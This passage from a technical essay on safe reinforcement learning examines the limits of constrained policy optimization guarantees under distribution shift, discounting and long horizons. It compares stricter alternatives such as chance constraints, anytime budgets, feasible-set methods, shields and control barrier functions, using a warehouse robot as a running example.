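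| Arm | PPO | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| Arm | CPO | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| Arm | CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
| Arm | Safe EWC | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

CPO reduced the walking robots' costs by more than 90% compared with PPO, so its constraint still worked over most of the training. But with the robot arm, CPO's cost spiked when the task changed from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned later.

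Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint. The first spike does not show this, because the arm may never have learned to avoid the mug on its way to the button. The second spike is better evidence, because the arm had already practised that task. Costs on the arm task also varied so much between runs that CPO's standard deviation was larger than its mean.

Safe EWC, the researchers' own method, uses elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how much each network parameter mattered for earlier tasks and penalizes changes to the important ones. It also subtracts five times the cost from the reward to discourage unsafe behaviour. Safe EWC avoided the spikes, but the arm completed only 14% of its tasks. Constrained reinforcement learning was supposed to replace fixed penalty weights, and this one was apparently too high for the arm.

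A second version kept the reward unchanged and gave less protection to parameters associated with costly actions, so that the network could unlearn those actions more easily. Its costs were about as high as those of unconstrained methods.

The experiments assume that the agent knows when the task changes. This assumption is reasonable if a robot loses a leg, but wear on a wheel may have no obvious starting point.

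### Inferring the change, or forecasting it

An agent may be able to infer from its own movements how the environment has changed. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* for simulated robots, with gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping varying between episodes. Their method predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions that a neural network has learned in advance. It fits the weights to the robot's recent movements, so a robot on a slippery floor soon has different weights from one on a rough floor. Both the policy and the shield use these weights, and neither needs retraining.

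When the robot comes near a hazard, the shield draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It subtracts a margin from the predicted distance to the hazard, and this margin grows if recent predictions have been poor. The shield then picks at random from the best actions that still look safe. If none look safe, it takes the least dangerous candidate.

The theorem for this shield limits the long-run share of steps that incur a cost:

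**cost rate ≤ δ + ε̄ (1 − δ)**

Here δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds the margin (not the δ that sets the size of CPO's trust region), and ε̄ reflects how often the robot has no safe action available. The experiments aimed for a δ of 2%. If a safe action were always available, the average would be limited to 20 unsafe steps in 1,000, just inside the usual budget of 25. With an ε̄ of 5%, the limit would be 69. Both δ and ε̄ can rise in an unfamiliar environment, and the guarantee still limits only the average number of unsafe steps.

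The researchers trained with each physical parameter between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and with more obstacles. Their full method, which also trains the policy to avoid risky actions, achieved high rewards and low costs on all the tasks. The shield was active in 7% to 29% of steps, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to run.

CPO also kept its costs low in these tests, although it earned less reward. It had the advantages of receiving the true physical parameters as inputs and training with a cost limit of zero, which may have left it a margin for unfamiliar conditions. Still, the result shows that CPO's policies do not always become unsafe when conditions change.

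Forecasts could help even before the environment changes. Tomashevskiy tested this in simulated motorway merging, where traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise changed between episodes. The method infers the current conditions from the first movements of an episode and forecasts the conditions in later episodes. It uses these to predict, cautiously, the car's distance to other vehicles, and blocks manoeuvres that would bring it too close.

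When each episode had a 30% chance of new conditions, agents without a safety layer collided in 17.5% of cases. A fixed distance rule reduced this to 6.7%, a rule adapted to the current conditions to 2.7%, and a rule that also used forecasts to 2.0%. Adapting to current conditions helped much more than forecasting. The tests did not include CPO. In a setting where conditions never changed, the full safety layer still cut one agent's collision rate from 5.6% to 0.2%, so much of the layer's benefit is probably unrelated to distribution shift.

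Tomashevskiy's paper on adjustment speed examines whether an agent can adapt before it causes harm. The method uses past training to estimate the largest change after which the agent can return to safe behaviour within a set time. If the forecast change is larger, the method restricts the agent's actions in advance. In another merging experiment, this lowered the violation rate from 6.9% to 4.4% in the 1,000 steps after a change.

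The experiment provides little evidence about recovery, though. Conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each 1,000-step window contained hundreds of further changes. The unprotected agent's violation rate was almost the same 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change as immediately after it. The paper also doesn't fully report driving performance, so the protected agents may simply have driven more cautiously.

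### Preparing for the worst of a chosen set

A designer can also include possible changes in the constraint itself. A robust constrained Markov decision process replaces the single P with an uncertainty set 𝒰 of transition probabilities, and requires the policy to stay within its budget under all of them:

**maximize the lowest J(π) over all P in 𝒰, subject to the highest J_C(π) over all P in 𝒰 being at most d**

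A robust constraint requires the robot to meet the cost budget in every environment in the set. Training on a range of conditions, as in the experiments with varying friction and mass, constrains only the average cost over that range. A robot could then satisfy its constraint by being very safe on rough floors and unsafe on slippery ones.

A robust guarantee covers only the environments in its uncertainty set. The robot with the faulty wheel has a discounted cost budget of 5, with γ = 0.99. If the designer allows for a jamming probability of up to 0.0005 per step, the worst expected cost is 4.7 and the policy passes. If the wheel later jams with probability 0.002 per step, the expected cost is 16.5, and the guarantee doesn't apply because that probability is outside the set. A robust constraint also uses the same cost function as before, so it doesn't protect against harms that function doesn't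 measure.

The designer also cannot simply choose a very large set. Suppose 𝒰 includes every change with an η of up to 0.001, and the warehouse has a danger zone where the robot could get stuck permanently. The set includes an environment where the robot has a one in 1,000 chance of ending up there at every step, whatever it does. Every policy would have a worst-case cost of at least 9.0, so none could meet a budget of 5. The designer has to decide which changes are plausible, which requires knowledge of wheels and floors that the algorithm cannot provide.

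Tomashevskiy's merging experiment includes a robust check of this kind, although it runs while the car drives and does not solve a full robust CMDP. The method builds a set of plausible traffic conditions around each forecast, sized according to its past forecasting errors. It accepts a manoeuvre only if the car would keep a safe distance under the worst conditions it finds in that set. With these calibrated sets, the collision rate fell from 2.0% to 0.2%. The calibration assumes that future forecasting errors will resemble past ones, so traffic unlike any in the earlier episodes could fall outside the set.

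## What does the guarantee say about an agent that runs for years?

Suppose the warehouse never changes and the robot works around the clock. At 1,000 steps per ten-minute episode, it takes about 53 million steps a year. CPO's theorem bounds a discounted sum of costs, and at the usual discount factors nearly all of those steps have almost no weight in the sum.

### Harms that arrive late

At γ = 0.99, a harm 1,000 steps ahead counts for 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004, of the same harm now. The expected discounted cost also equals the expected undiscounted cost of a robot that someone switches off with probability 1 − γ after every step. At γ = 0.99, that robot lasts 100 steps, or one minute, on average.

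Now consider a catastrophe that costs 1, can happen only once and is the only source of cost. If it happens at step T or earlier, it adds at least γ^T to the discounted cost. The expected discounted cost is therefore at least γ^T times the probability of a catastrophe by step T. For a policy within a budget of d, this gives a discounted version of Markov's inequality:

**P(catastrophe by step T) ≤ d/γ^T**

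At T = 1,000, the right side is about 23,000 × d. With a budget of d = 0.001, the limit on the probability of a catastrophe is 0.3% at step 100 and 15% at step 500. From step 688 it exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. A robot that behaves perfectly for 688 steps and then causes a catastrophe in every run would meet this budget. To limit the probability to 0.1% over a full year, the designer would need a budget with about 229,000 zeros after the decimal point.

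This is the worst case, in which all the risk comes late. If the risk is the same at every step, the same budget limits it to about d(1 − γ), or one in 100,000 per step. Discounting itself then does no harm, although even this risk adds up to 63% over 100,000 steps, or about 17 hours. But optimizing against a discounted cost does not favor spreading the risk evenly. Agnihotri and colleagues warn that discounted costs push the algorithm towards policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term.

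*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) contains a theorem with the same γ^T factor. To keep the robot in a safe set up to step T with probability at least 99%, its proof limits the discounted expected number of unsafe steps to 0.01 × γ^T. The theorem also assumes that a far safer policy is available. For T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, that policy's chance of *ever* leaving the safe set must be at most about four in a billion.

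### Raising the discount factor

A designer could raise γ to give more weight to harms in the next year. For a harm one year ahead to keep half its weight, γ would have to be about 1 − 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. CPO's slack grows with 1/(1 − γ)², so at δ = 0.01 the slack would be about 8 × 10¹⁴ × ε_C, while the largest possible discounted cost would be about 8 × 10⁷.

The same problem affects language models, which developers usually train without discounting. According to *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026), the trust region in which the classical theory guarantees improvement has a radius of (1 − γ)/(8γ). Without discounting, γ = 1 and the radius is zero, so the guarantee covers no update. The paper adds that a trust region can still stabilize training in this case if the designer tunes its size.

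Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, trace the explosion to the older proof, which allows for effects that never fade. In many environments effects do fade. For example, the aisle a robot entered this morning hardly matters by evening. They therefore replace one factor of 1/(1 − γ) with a coefficient τ that measures how long such effects last. For the new policy in the toy warehouse, τ is about 2.2 at γ = 0.99, compared with 100 in the older proof.

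Their bound stays finite as γ approaches 1, which helps explain why trust-region algorithms work well at high discount factors. But it assumes an environment where, under every policy, the robot eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting.

### Risk over thousands of episodes

An operator can also give every step full weight by counting undiscounted cost within each episode. The risk then builds up across episodes. If each episode independently has probability p of a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe in N episodes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

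| Risk per episode | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes | 52,560 episodes (one year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 41% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.1% |

One robot completes 10,000 episodes in about ten weeks, and a fleet of 100 completes them in 17 hours. To keep the total risk to 1% over that many episodes, the risk per episode, p, must be close to one in a million. The number of episodes, N, does not appear in CPO's theorem, so the operator has to choose an operating life and work back to a budget for each episode.

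Episodes may also depend on each other, in which case the probability of at least one catastrophe in N episodes can be anywhere from p to N × p, capped at 1. Suppose one robot in 1,000 has a fault that causes a catastrophe in every episode, and the other robots never have a catastrophe. For a robot picked at random, p is still 0.001, but the risk over 1,000 episodes is 0.1%, instead of the 63% it would be if episodes were independent.

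This kind of dependence leaves the expected number of catastrophes unchanged but concentrates them into fewer occasions. A fleet of 1,000 robots running the same network could go years without an accident and then have 1,000 on the same day.

Dependence between episodes matters less when the risk per episode is very small. If p is one in a million, the risk over 10,000 episodes is at most 1%, however the episodes are related.

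### One robot's life and the average over many

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the average over episodes is misleading. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The robot averages about 89 points per trip on the direct route and 80 on the safe one, but if it always takes the direct route, it will almost surely be destroyed eventually and earn nothing afterwards.

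A reward process is ergodic if the average over time in one long run equals the average over many runs at a single moment. These averages can differ greatly. Suppose a player starts with 100 points and stakes everything on a fair coin each round, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The expected total grows by 5% per round, reaching about 13,000 after 100 rounds, because a few extremely lucky players raise the average. But one win and one loss together multiply the total by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the median player has about half a point left.

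In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), researchers trained PPO, a standard algorithm, on this game, and the trained players still ended with less than they started with. When they transformed the totals so that PPO optimized growth within a single run, it learned to win. *Beyond expected value* (2025) instead adds an estimate of that growth rate to the usual objective. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that these methods have so far worked only in simple environments, such as a two-joint arm and a simulated lunar lander.

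The approach has critics. In 2023, Hulme and co-authors, including Baumann, replied in *Econ Journal Watch* to a critique of "growth-optimal approaches" to decisions under uncertainty. One objection to the delivery example is that expected value gives the right answer if it is calculated over the robot's whole life. Over N trips, the direct route earns an expected total of 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^N) points and the safe route earns 80 × N, so the safe route is ahead from the 23rd trip onwards. The mistake was to treat each trip as a separate episode that begins with a working robot.

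For some kinds of reward, the transformation is also equivalent to transformations already used in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning. A critic could reasonably conclude that averaging is harmless if the designer averages the right quantity.

This objection seems correct for the delivery robot, but it does little to reassure users of CPO, because benchmarks do start every episode with a working robot. Discounting can also cause the same mistake, even when the calculation covers the robot's whole life. If each trip counts for less than about 92% of the one before, the direct route again has the higher expected total.

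### Limiting the long-run average

Average-cost methods remove the discount and limit the cost per step over an unlimited run:

J̄_C(π) = the limit, as N grows, of E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{N−1} ]/N

A budget of 25 steps in danger per 1,000 becomes a limit of 0.025, and a violation in the tenth year counts as much as one today. ACPO, the algorithm of Agnihotri and colleagues, adapts CPO's update to this measure. With ℓ for the budget per step, its theorem is:

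**J̄_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ ℓ + √(2(δ + V)) σ ε̄_C**

V is the square of b⁺, the current policy's violation of the budget. ε̄_C is the counterpart of ε_C for average costs. σ replaces γ, and is large if the robot's starting state affects its later states for a long time. Agnihotri and colleagues define σ as 1/√(1 − λ), where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the new policy's matrix of transition probabilities.

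The square root appears to be a mistake. In the toy warehouse, λ is 0.55 under the new policy and the average total variation between the policies is 0.125. The proof would then limit the change in the aisle's long-run share to 0.19, but the share rises from 17% to 44%, a change of 0.28. Without the square root, the limit is also 0.28, which matches Dai and Gluzman's τ. The bound still has the right form, but an engineer should use τ instead of σ.

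In experiments, ACPO earned 52.5% more average reward than CPO on Point-Gather and 41.1% more on Ant-Gather, without violating the constraints more. But it exceeded its limits more often on two larger traffic tasks. Each test run lasted only 1,000 steps, so the results are weak evidence about years of operation.

### Catastrophes that end the run

ACPO requires the environment to be "ergodic and unichain" (Agnihotri, 2025, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*). In an ergodic environment, the robot can get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows, and does not move through them in a fixed cycle. A wrecked robot is in an absorbing state, which an agent can enter but never leave. Baumann and colleagues point out that such states are common in safe reinforcement learning and break the ergodicity assumption.

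The long-run average cost also can't distinguish a policy that wrecks the robot early from one that wrecks it late. If a wrecked robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step from then on, a policy that wrecks it after 1,000 steps on average has a long-run average cost of 1, and so does a policy that wrecks it after a trillion. If the wreck instead incurs a single cost of 1, both policies have an average of 0, because a single cost averaged over unlimited time is zero. In each case, the constraint either accepts both policies or rejects both.

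If the robot has probability q of being wrecked at each step, λ is at least 1 − q. In the simplest case, with one working state and one wrecked state, τ is 1/q, so a robot with a one-in-a-million risk per step has a τ of a million. A safer robot has a larger τ, which makes the bound even looser.

The assumption is reasonable if someone can replace the robot. A wreck is then temporary, and a limit on the average cost restricts how often wrecks happen. With a cost of 1 per wreck and a budget of one in a million per step, the operator would lose about one robot a week. The operator may accept that loss, but replacing the robot doesn't help a person it has injured.

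A designer can avoid the infinite horizon by fixing an operating life of T steps and limiting the probability that the agent enters any unsafe state during it. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train policies under such a chance constraint in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their guarantee weakens with each update. If each update has a 0.001% chance of breaking it, the chance that at least one of 1,000 updates breaks it is up to 1%.

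The length of the runs is a bigger obstacle. At that confidence level, estimating the safety probability to within 0.01 takes about 258,000 runs per update under their formula, and each run must last the whole operating life. This is feasible in a fast simulator when the operating life is a few minutes, but not on a real floor when it is several years.

### Agents that nobody resets

CPO's theorem also assumes that every episode begins from the same starting distribution μ. In a laboratory, someone can reset the robot between episodes, but a long-running robot has to start each job wherever the last one left it. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain, 2021) argues that people often cannot reset real systems safely, and that resets can disrupt a working business.

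Their algorithm continues from the robot's current state after each update, so it measures cost and reward from that state, although the goal is to improve the policy's performance from the original start. They prove that the update still points in a useful direction if the robot would visit similar states from both places. The states visited from each must match more closely as the policy approaches the optimum. If the robot is stuck behind a shelf, its data may contain almost no information about the rest of the warehouse.

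Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep the discount because undiscounted methods don't account for what happens before the system settles into its long-run behaviour. A fatal accident can easily happen in that period. Their proof covers learning without resets, but they leave a guarantee of safety during learning to future work.

Other researchers try to ensure that the agent can get back from wherever it explores. Baumann and colleagues describe methods that assume fatal states exist and explore only the part of the environment from which the agent can always return. In 2018, Eysenbach and colleagues trained a second policy to bring the agent back to its starting state, so that it could practise without a person to reset it. Such a policy can move a robot out of a dead end but cannot reverse an injury. A long-running robot would need a way back before it tries anything new, and it would have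 to know which actions are irreversible without testing them.

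## Which methods give stronger guarantees, and what do they assume?

CPO's theorem limits the average cost across episodes, while stricter methods limit how often an episode goes wrong, the cost of any single episode, or which states the robot can ever enter. These methods usually need something CPO does not, such as a starting policy that is already safe or a model of how the warehouse responds to the robot.

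### Chance constraints on a whole episode

If δ is the probability of an unsafe episode that the designer accepts (not the size of CPO's trust region), a chance constraint on the whole episode is:

**P(the robot is in a safe state at every step of the episode) ≥ 1 − δ**

The method of Mestres and colleagues, RSGF-RL, enforces this by adjusting the direction of each update. Let v be the probability of an unsafe episode minus δ, so a policy meets the constraint if v ≤ 0. Let g_v be the gradient of v and g_R the gradient of the expected reward. Among all directions x that satisfy the following condition, the algorithm picks the one closest to g_R:

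**αv + g_vᵀx + (β/2)‖x‖² ≤ 0**

It then moves the network's parameters a small step in that direction. If the policy is safer than it needs to be, v is negative and x may raise the risk a little. If the policy is over its limit, x has to lower the risk. The squared term allows for the error from treating risk as a linear function of the parameters. With exact values, small enough steps and a safe starting policy, every later policy meets the constraint, without the slack that CPO's guarantee allows.

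In practice, the values must be estimated from samples, so the paper also proves a version of the guarantee for estimates. With high probability, the excess over the limit stays below a term that depends on the estimation errors. The theorem allows an unsafe starting policy, but it then guarantees only that the excess shrinks by a factor of 1 − αh per update, where h is the step size. In the experiments on teaching a humanoid robot to squat, αh was 0.00001 and training took about 6,000 updates. At that rate, the guaranteed reduction over the whole run is only about 6% of the starting excess.

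The experiments differ from the theorem in other ways too. The theorem needs many complete episodes per update, but the squatting experiment used 4,096 simulated robots for 24 steps each, less than half a second of movement. The researchers also dropped the direct chance constraint because it tended to stall learning. They suspect the signal was too sparse, since it records only whether an episode was safe.

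Their replacement puts a cost on each unsafe step and limits the expected discounted total. Without discounting, a limit of δ on that total also limits the probability of an unsafe episode to δ, by Markov's inequality. With discounting, the paper proves a weaker limit of δ times the average of γ^(−t) over the episode. For the humanoid, δ was 0.1, γ was 0.99 and an episode had 500 steps, so the limit is about 3. For a drone with 1,000-step episodes and a δ of 0.05, it is about 115. Both limits exceed 1, so the theorem does not constrain the probability of an unsafe episode in either experiment.

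The evidence for RSGF-RL's safety is therefore observational, and it is fairly good. Over five training runs, the humanoid learned to crawl and squat while staying within its height limits, but an unconstrained method did not keep it within them. At squatting, RSGF-RL was safer than CPO and performed better. The policies also worked on a real humanoid and a real drone without further training. An ordinary penalty did about as well at squatting when its weight was right, but nobody could tell the right weight in advance. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not meet all the theorem's conditions, and that its guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

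### A budget for every episode

An almost-sure budget applies to the total cost of each episode:

**P(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d) = 1**

Without discounting, a budget of 25 accepts the steady policy and rejects the erratic one. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, enforce such a budget by telling the agent how much of it is left. The remaining budget z starts at d. After a step with cost c, it becomes:

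**z_new = (z − c)/γ**

The agent's state includes z, the remaining cost budget. Dividing the remainder by γ after each step restates it in terms of the next step, when costs count for less. The agent receives its normal reward while z is at least zero and a penalty at every step once z is negative. Because costs are never negative, z stays negative once the budget is overspent.

If the penalty were infinite, any chance of exceeding the budget would make a policy infinitely bad, so the best policy would never exceed it as long as some policy could avoid doing so. But algorithms need a finite penalty. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable values converge to those of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty grows, and that for any finite penalty, some best policy needs only the ordinary state and z. The proofs do not establish how often a policy exceeds the budget at a particular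 penalty.

If the penalty is 10 points per step and the reward's discount factor is 0.99, a robot that exceeds the budget loses about 1,000 points in total. It should therefore take a shortcut that gains 1 point whenever the chance of exceeding the budget is below about one in 1,000. The method is again a trade-off against a fixed penalty, although the penalty applies only after the budget is gone.

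Sauté RL is easy to adopt because it changes the environment, not the learning algorithm. A designer can also vary the starting budget during training to get one policy for many budgets. Sootla and colleagues report that their versions can outperform leading methods when meeting the constraint is especially important. But when Tetteh and Fleming added the remaining budget to the state in navigation tasks, the worst episodes were still far over budget.

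### The warehouse robot at step 600

Suppose the warehouse robot has used 24 of its 25 allowed danger-zone steps by step 600 and is at the entrance to the picking aisle. A trip through the aisle delivers a box and takes 5 more steps in a danger zone.

A policy that doesn't take past costs as input acts the same way here as on any other visit to the entrance. If it usually enters the aisle, it enters now, and the episode's cost rises to 29. An expected-cost budget allows this if other episodes cost little enough to keep the average within budget.

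With its undiscounted remaining budget, z, in its state, the robot can observe that z is 1. The first step in the aisle would bring z to 0 and the second to −1, and the robot would then receive penalties for almost 400 steps. A well-trained policy would wait, or use the narrow corridor for the rest of the episode. If the robot had spent only 10 steps in the aisle by then, z would be 15 and it could still make three trips. The robot also blocks the fire exit in the corridor, so the stricter budget makes that unmodelled harm worse.

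Discounting changes the result completely. With γ = 0.995 and a discounted budget of 25, the remainder depends on when the robot spent its 24 steps:

| Steps in danger so far | Remaining budget z at step 600 | Further steps in danger allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 24, undiscounted budget | 1 | 1 |
| 24, all at the start, discounted budget | about 47 | 53 |
| 24, spread evenly, discounted budget | about 350 | all 400 |

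In the last row, the robot could stay in the aisle until the end of the episode and still satisfy its budget with probability 1. An operator who wants at most 25 steps in the aisle has to count cost without a discount.

### Budgets that hold at every step

When costs are never negative, a total that ends within budget was within budget at every earlier step. This isn't guaranteed if some steps restore the budget. For example, suppose a car with a 50-litre tank needs 60 litres to reach the next filling station, where it would take on 40. Its net consumption would be 20 litres, well within the tank's capacity, but it would run out of fuel before reaching the station.

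McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a constraint that rules this out:

**P(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_k ≤ d for every step k) = 1**

Their exact method adds the running total to the state. Starting from zero, it lists every combination of state and total that the agent can reach, and removes each action that might take the total over budget. An ordinary planning algorithm then finds the best policy among the remaining actions. A robot halfway down the aisle with no budget left has no permitted action, so the algorithm treats such dead ends as infinitely bad, and the policy avoids actions that could lead to them.

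The method relies on knowing every cost that an action could produce, however unlikely. Suppose someone blocks the aisle on 1% of trips, and the robot then spends 30 steps in danger instead of 5. The average cost of a trip is 5.25, so an expected-cost budget of 25 allows between four and five trips per episode. An anytime budget of 25 allows none, because any trip might cost 30. It would still allow none if the blockage happened once in a million trips. But if the blockage never appeared in the data used to build the model, the method would allow trips that can exceed the budget.

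McMahan and Zhu prove that small changes in costs or budgets can greatly reduce the best achievable reward. For instance, if every trip costs 5, the robot can make five trips with a budget of 25 but only four with 24.9. They also show that policies that ignore past costs can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even with a single state, two actions and two steps. However, the best policy never has to randomize, as it may have to under an expected-cost constraint.

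Their guarantee covers the finished policy. They leave open how to *learn* such a policy without breaking the budget on the way.

### How hard it is to compute a stricter policy

Finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. It is NP-hard because it includes the knapsack problem as a special case. For example, a robot might be offered one job at each step, each with its own reward and cost. Choosing the jobs with the highest total reward within the budget is the same as packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit.

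The number of possible running totals determines how hard a case is. With 15 jobs whose costs have many decimal places, there can be 2¹⁵, or 32,768, totals, and McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute. The warehouse robot's cost is 0 or 1 per step and its budget is 25, so only 26 totals are possible. Tracking the total makes its planning problem at most 26 times larger, which is manageable in a small model.

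For harder cases, the method can round costs down to multiples of some unit, which leaves fewer totals to consider. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that stays within the budget, but it may exceed the budget by up to an allowed margin. McMahan and Zhu's algorithm handled 100 steps in about two seconds when allowed to exceed the budget by 10%, and in less than a thousandth of a second when allowed to double it.

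A designer who can't accept any overrun can plan with a smaller budget, so that exceeding it still keeps the total within the real budget. This may sharply reduce the reward, as with the robot that loses a whole trip, but the reduction was small in McMahan and Zhu's tests.

With two or more constraints, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm for near-optimal deterministic policies under expected-cost, almost-sure or anytime constraints, but it handles only one constraint. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends efficient approximation to any fixed number of constraints and to chance constraints, which had lacked an efficient algorithm for over a decade. The resulting policy may exceed each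 limit by a small amount ε.

The later algorithm lets the agent divide its remaining budget among the possible next states. Suppose the robot has an expected-cost budget of 10, and the aisle ahead is quiet with probability 80% and busy with probability 20%. It could set aside 5 for the quiet case and 30 for the busy one, since 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10. Under an almost-sure constraint, neither amount could exceed 10. The algorithm finds a good division by dynamic programming, which combines solutions to smaller problems, and rounds the amounts to limit the number of possibilities.

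For a chance constraint, ε applies to both the failure probability and the cost. If the designer wants at most one failure in a million episodes, an ε of 0.01 would make the limit meaningless, and a much smaller ε requires far more computation.

These results help explain why expected-cost constraints are so common. A computer can efficiently find the best randomized policy under an expected-cost budget by solving a linear program. McMahan notes that the problem stays hard for the other constraint types, even when the policy may randomize. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical budgets involve few distinct costs. A bigger obstacle for a real robot is that the exact methods need a finite list of states with known probabilities, or enough experience to learn them.

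### States from which the robot can stay safe

Feasible-set methods account for future safety as well as present safety. A state belongs to a policy's feasible set if the policy, starting there, stays safe forever with probability 1. For example, a robot moving too fast to stop before it hits a shelf is outside the set, even though it has not hit anything yet.

RESPO, which Milan Ganai and colleagues published in 2023, is a reachability method, which means it estimates whether the robot can reach an unsafe state. Let φ(s) be the probability that the policy ever enters an unsafe state from s. Then φ(s) is 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise it is the average of φ over the possible next states. RESPO trains a network to satisfy this relation, and its safety depends on the network's accuracy. The policy uses the network's predictions in much the same way as Tetteh and Fleming's feasibility gating,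 which failed to control the worst episodes in navigation.

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, use a discounted risk score instead. In its simplest form, the score of a state is:

**F(s) = E[γ^N], where N is the number of steps until the first violation**

If no violation happens, γ^N counts as zero. The full version also gives higher scores to worse violations. Hao and colleagues prove that F(s) is zero if and only if s is in the feasible set.

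A trained network rarely outputs exactly zero, so in practice states that score below a small threshold count as safe. With γ = 0.99, a state that is certain to lead to a crash 500 steps later scores only 0.0066, so a threshold of 0.01 would count it as safe.

The CCPO algorithm combines two directions for changing the policy's parameters, one that raises reward and one that lowers the average risk score. If the two conflict, it removes from each direction the part that opposes the other. For example, if the reward direction is (1, 0) and the risk-lowering direction is (−1, 1), the corrected directions are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Their sum, (0.5, 1.5), makes progress towards both goals, as does any other mix with positive weights.

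Two of the paper's theorems concern these updates:

- When the directions conflict without being exact opposites, a small enough CCPO update raises the expected reward and lowers the average risk score.
- After finitely many updates, the average risk score stays within a chosen distance of the lowest score that the allowed parameters can achieve.

Both theorems assume exact gradients and a deterministic environment. The second also assumes that the risk gradient stays large wherever the risk is far above its minimum. Neither limits the number of violations, because the lowest achievable risk may be well above zero.

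The remaining results are empirical. In a simulated emergency-braking task, CCPO and CPO both stopped in time from all 15 starting states, but CCPO's cost was on average 1.05% above the optimum, while CPO's was 39% above. The next table gives the episode violation rate late in training for four navigation tasks, with the reward in brackets, averaged over five runs. FRI is an earlier method that gradually expands its estimate of the feasible region.

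| Task | CCPO | CPO | FRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 4.9% (23.7) | 50.2% (22.4) | 4.8% (18.1) |
| CarGoal | 0.5% (28.6) | 46.9% (12.7) | 6.6% (30.7) |
| DoggoGoal | 0.3% (25.1) | 4.8% (25.7) | 8.3% (10.1) |
| RacecarGoal | 4.5% (13.9) | 26.1% (17.7) | 83.6% (25.9) |

CCPO had far fewer violations than CPO on every task, with little or no loss of reward on the first three. On RacecarGoal, its reward was 22% lower than CPO's. FRI's results show that a learned feasible region can be unreliable. On DoggoGoal, the standard deviation of FRI's reward was larger than the mean, so some runs probably learned very little. On RacecarGoal, FRI had the highest reward but also violated the constraint most often.

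These results look much better than Tetteh and Fleming's on a similar PointGoal task, but the two papers measure safety differently, so we can't compare them directly. A violation rate of 4.9%, or about one in 20, would still be unacceptable if each violation could injure someone.

### Shields and control barrier functions

A shield can work even if the policy is unsafe. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and co-authors described how to generate shields automatically from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment.

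For the warehouse, an engineer could divide the floor into cells and assume that a person moves at most one cell per step. A program then constructs the shield as follows:

1. List every combination of the robot's position and speed and the person's position. Delete those in which they collide.
2. Delete any remaining combination in which each of the robot's actions could lead to a deleted one, depending on where the person moves.
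3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to delete.

In every combination that survives, the robot has at least one action that leads only to surviving combinations. If the robot starts in one of them and the shield permits only such actions, it never collides with the person. This holds in every episode, including during training, however bad the policy is. The proof does not apply if the person runs two cells in one step, because the model does not include that move.

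Listing combinations is impractical for a robot with continuous positions and many joints. Engineers can use a control barrier function instead, which is a function h(s) that is at least zero in safe states and measures the remaining safety margin. For a robot heading towards a shelf, h could be the distance to the shelf minus the stopping distance. With a setting κ between 0 and 1, the filter requires:

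**h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) × h(current state)**

Of the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the policy's proposal. With κ = 0.1, a margin of 1 metre may shrink to 0.9 metres after one step and 0.81 after two. The margin never becomes negative, because each step can reduce it by at most a tenth of its current value.

Small errors in the model can weaken this guarantee only by a limited amount. If the true margin h after each step is at most e smaller than predicted, h never falls below −e/κ. With κ = 0.1, an error of 1 centimetre per step could cause an overshoot of up to 10 centimetres, which the designer can allow for by adding 10 centimetres to the robot's required distance.

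Large errors in the model can make the filter fail. A robot moving at 2 metres per second with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second needs 2 metres to stop. If a wet floor halves its braking, it needs 4 metres. A filter designed for the dry floor might start braking only 2 metres from a shelf, and the robot would then hit the shelf at about 1.4 metres per second. The designer also has to find a function h for which a permitted action always exists, which is difficult for robots with complicated dynamics.

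Filters with less certain models can still help a great deal, as they did in Tomashevskiy's motorway tests and Kwon and colleagues' diabetes simulations. But neither result is as strong as a proof with a correct model.

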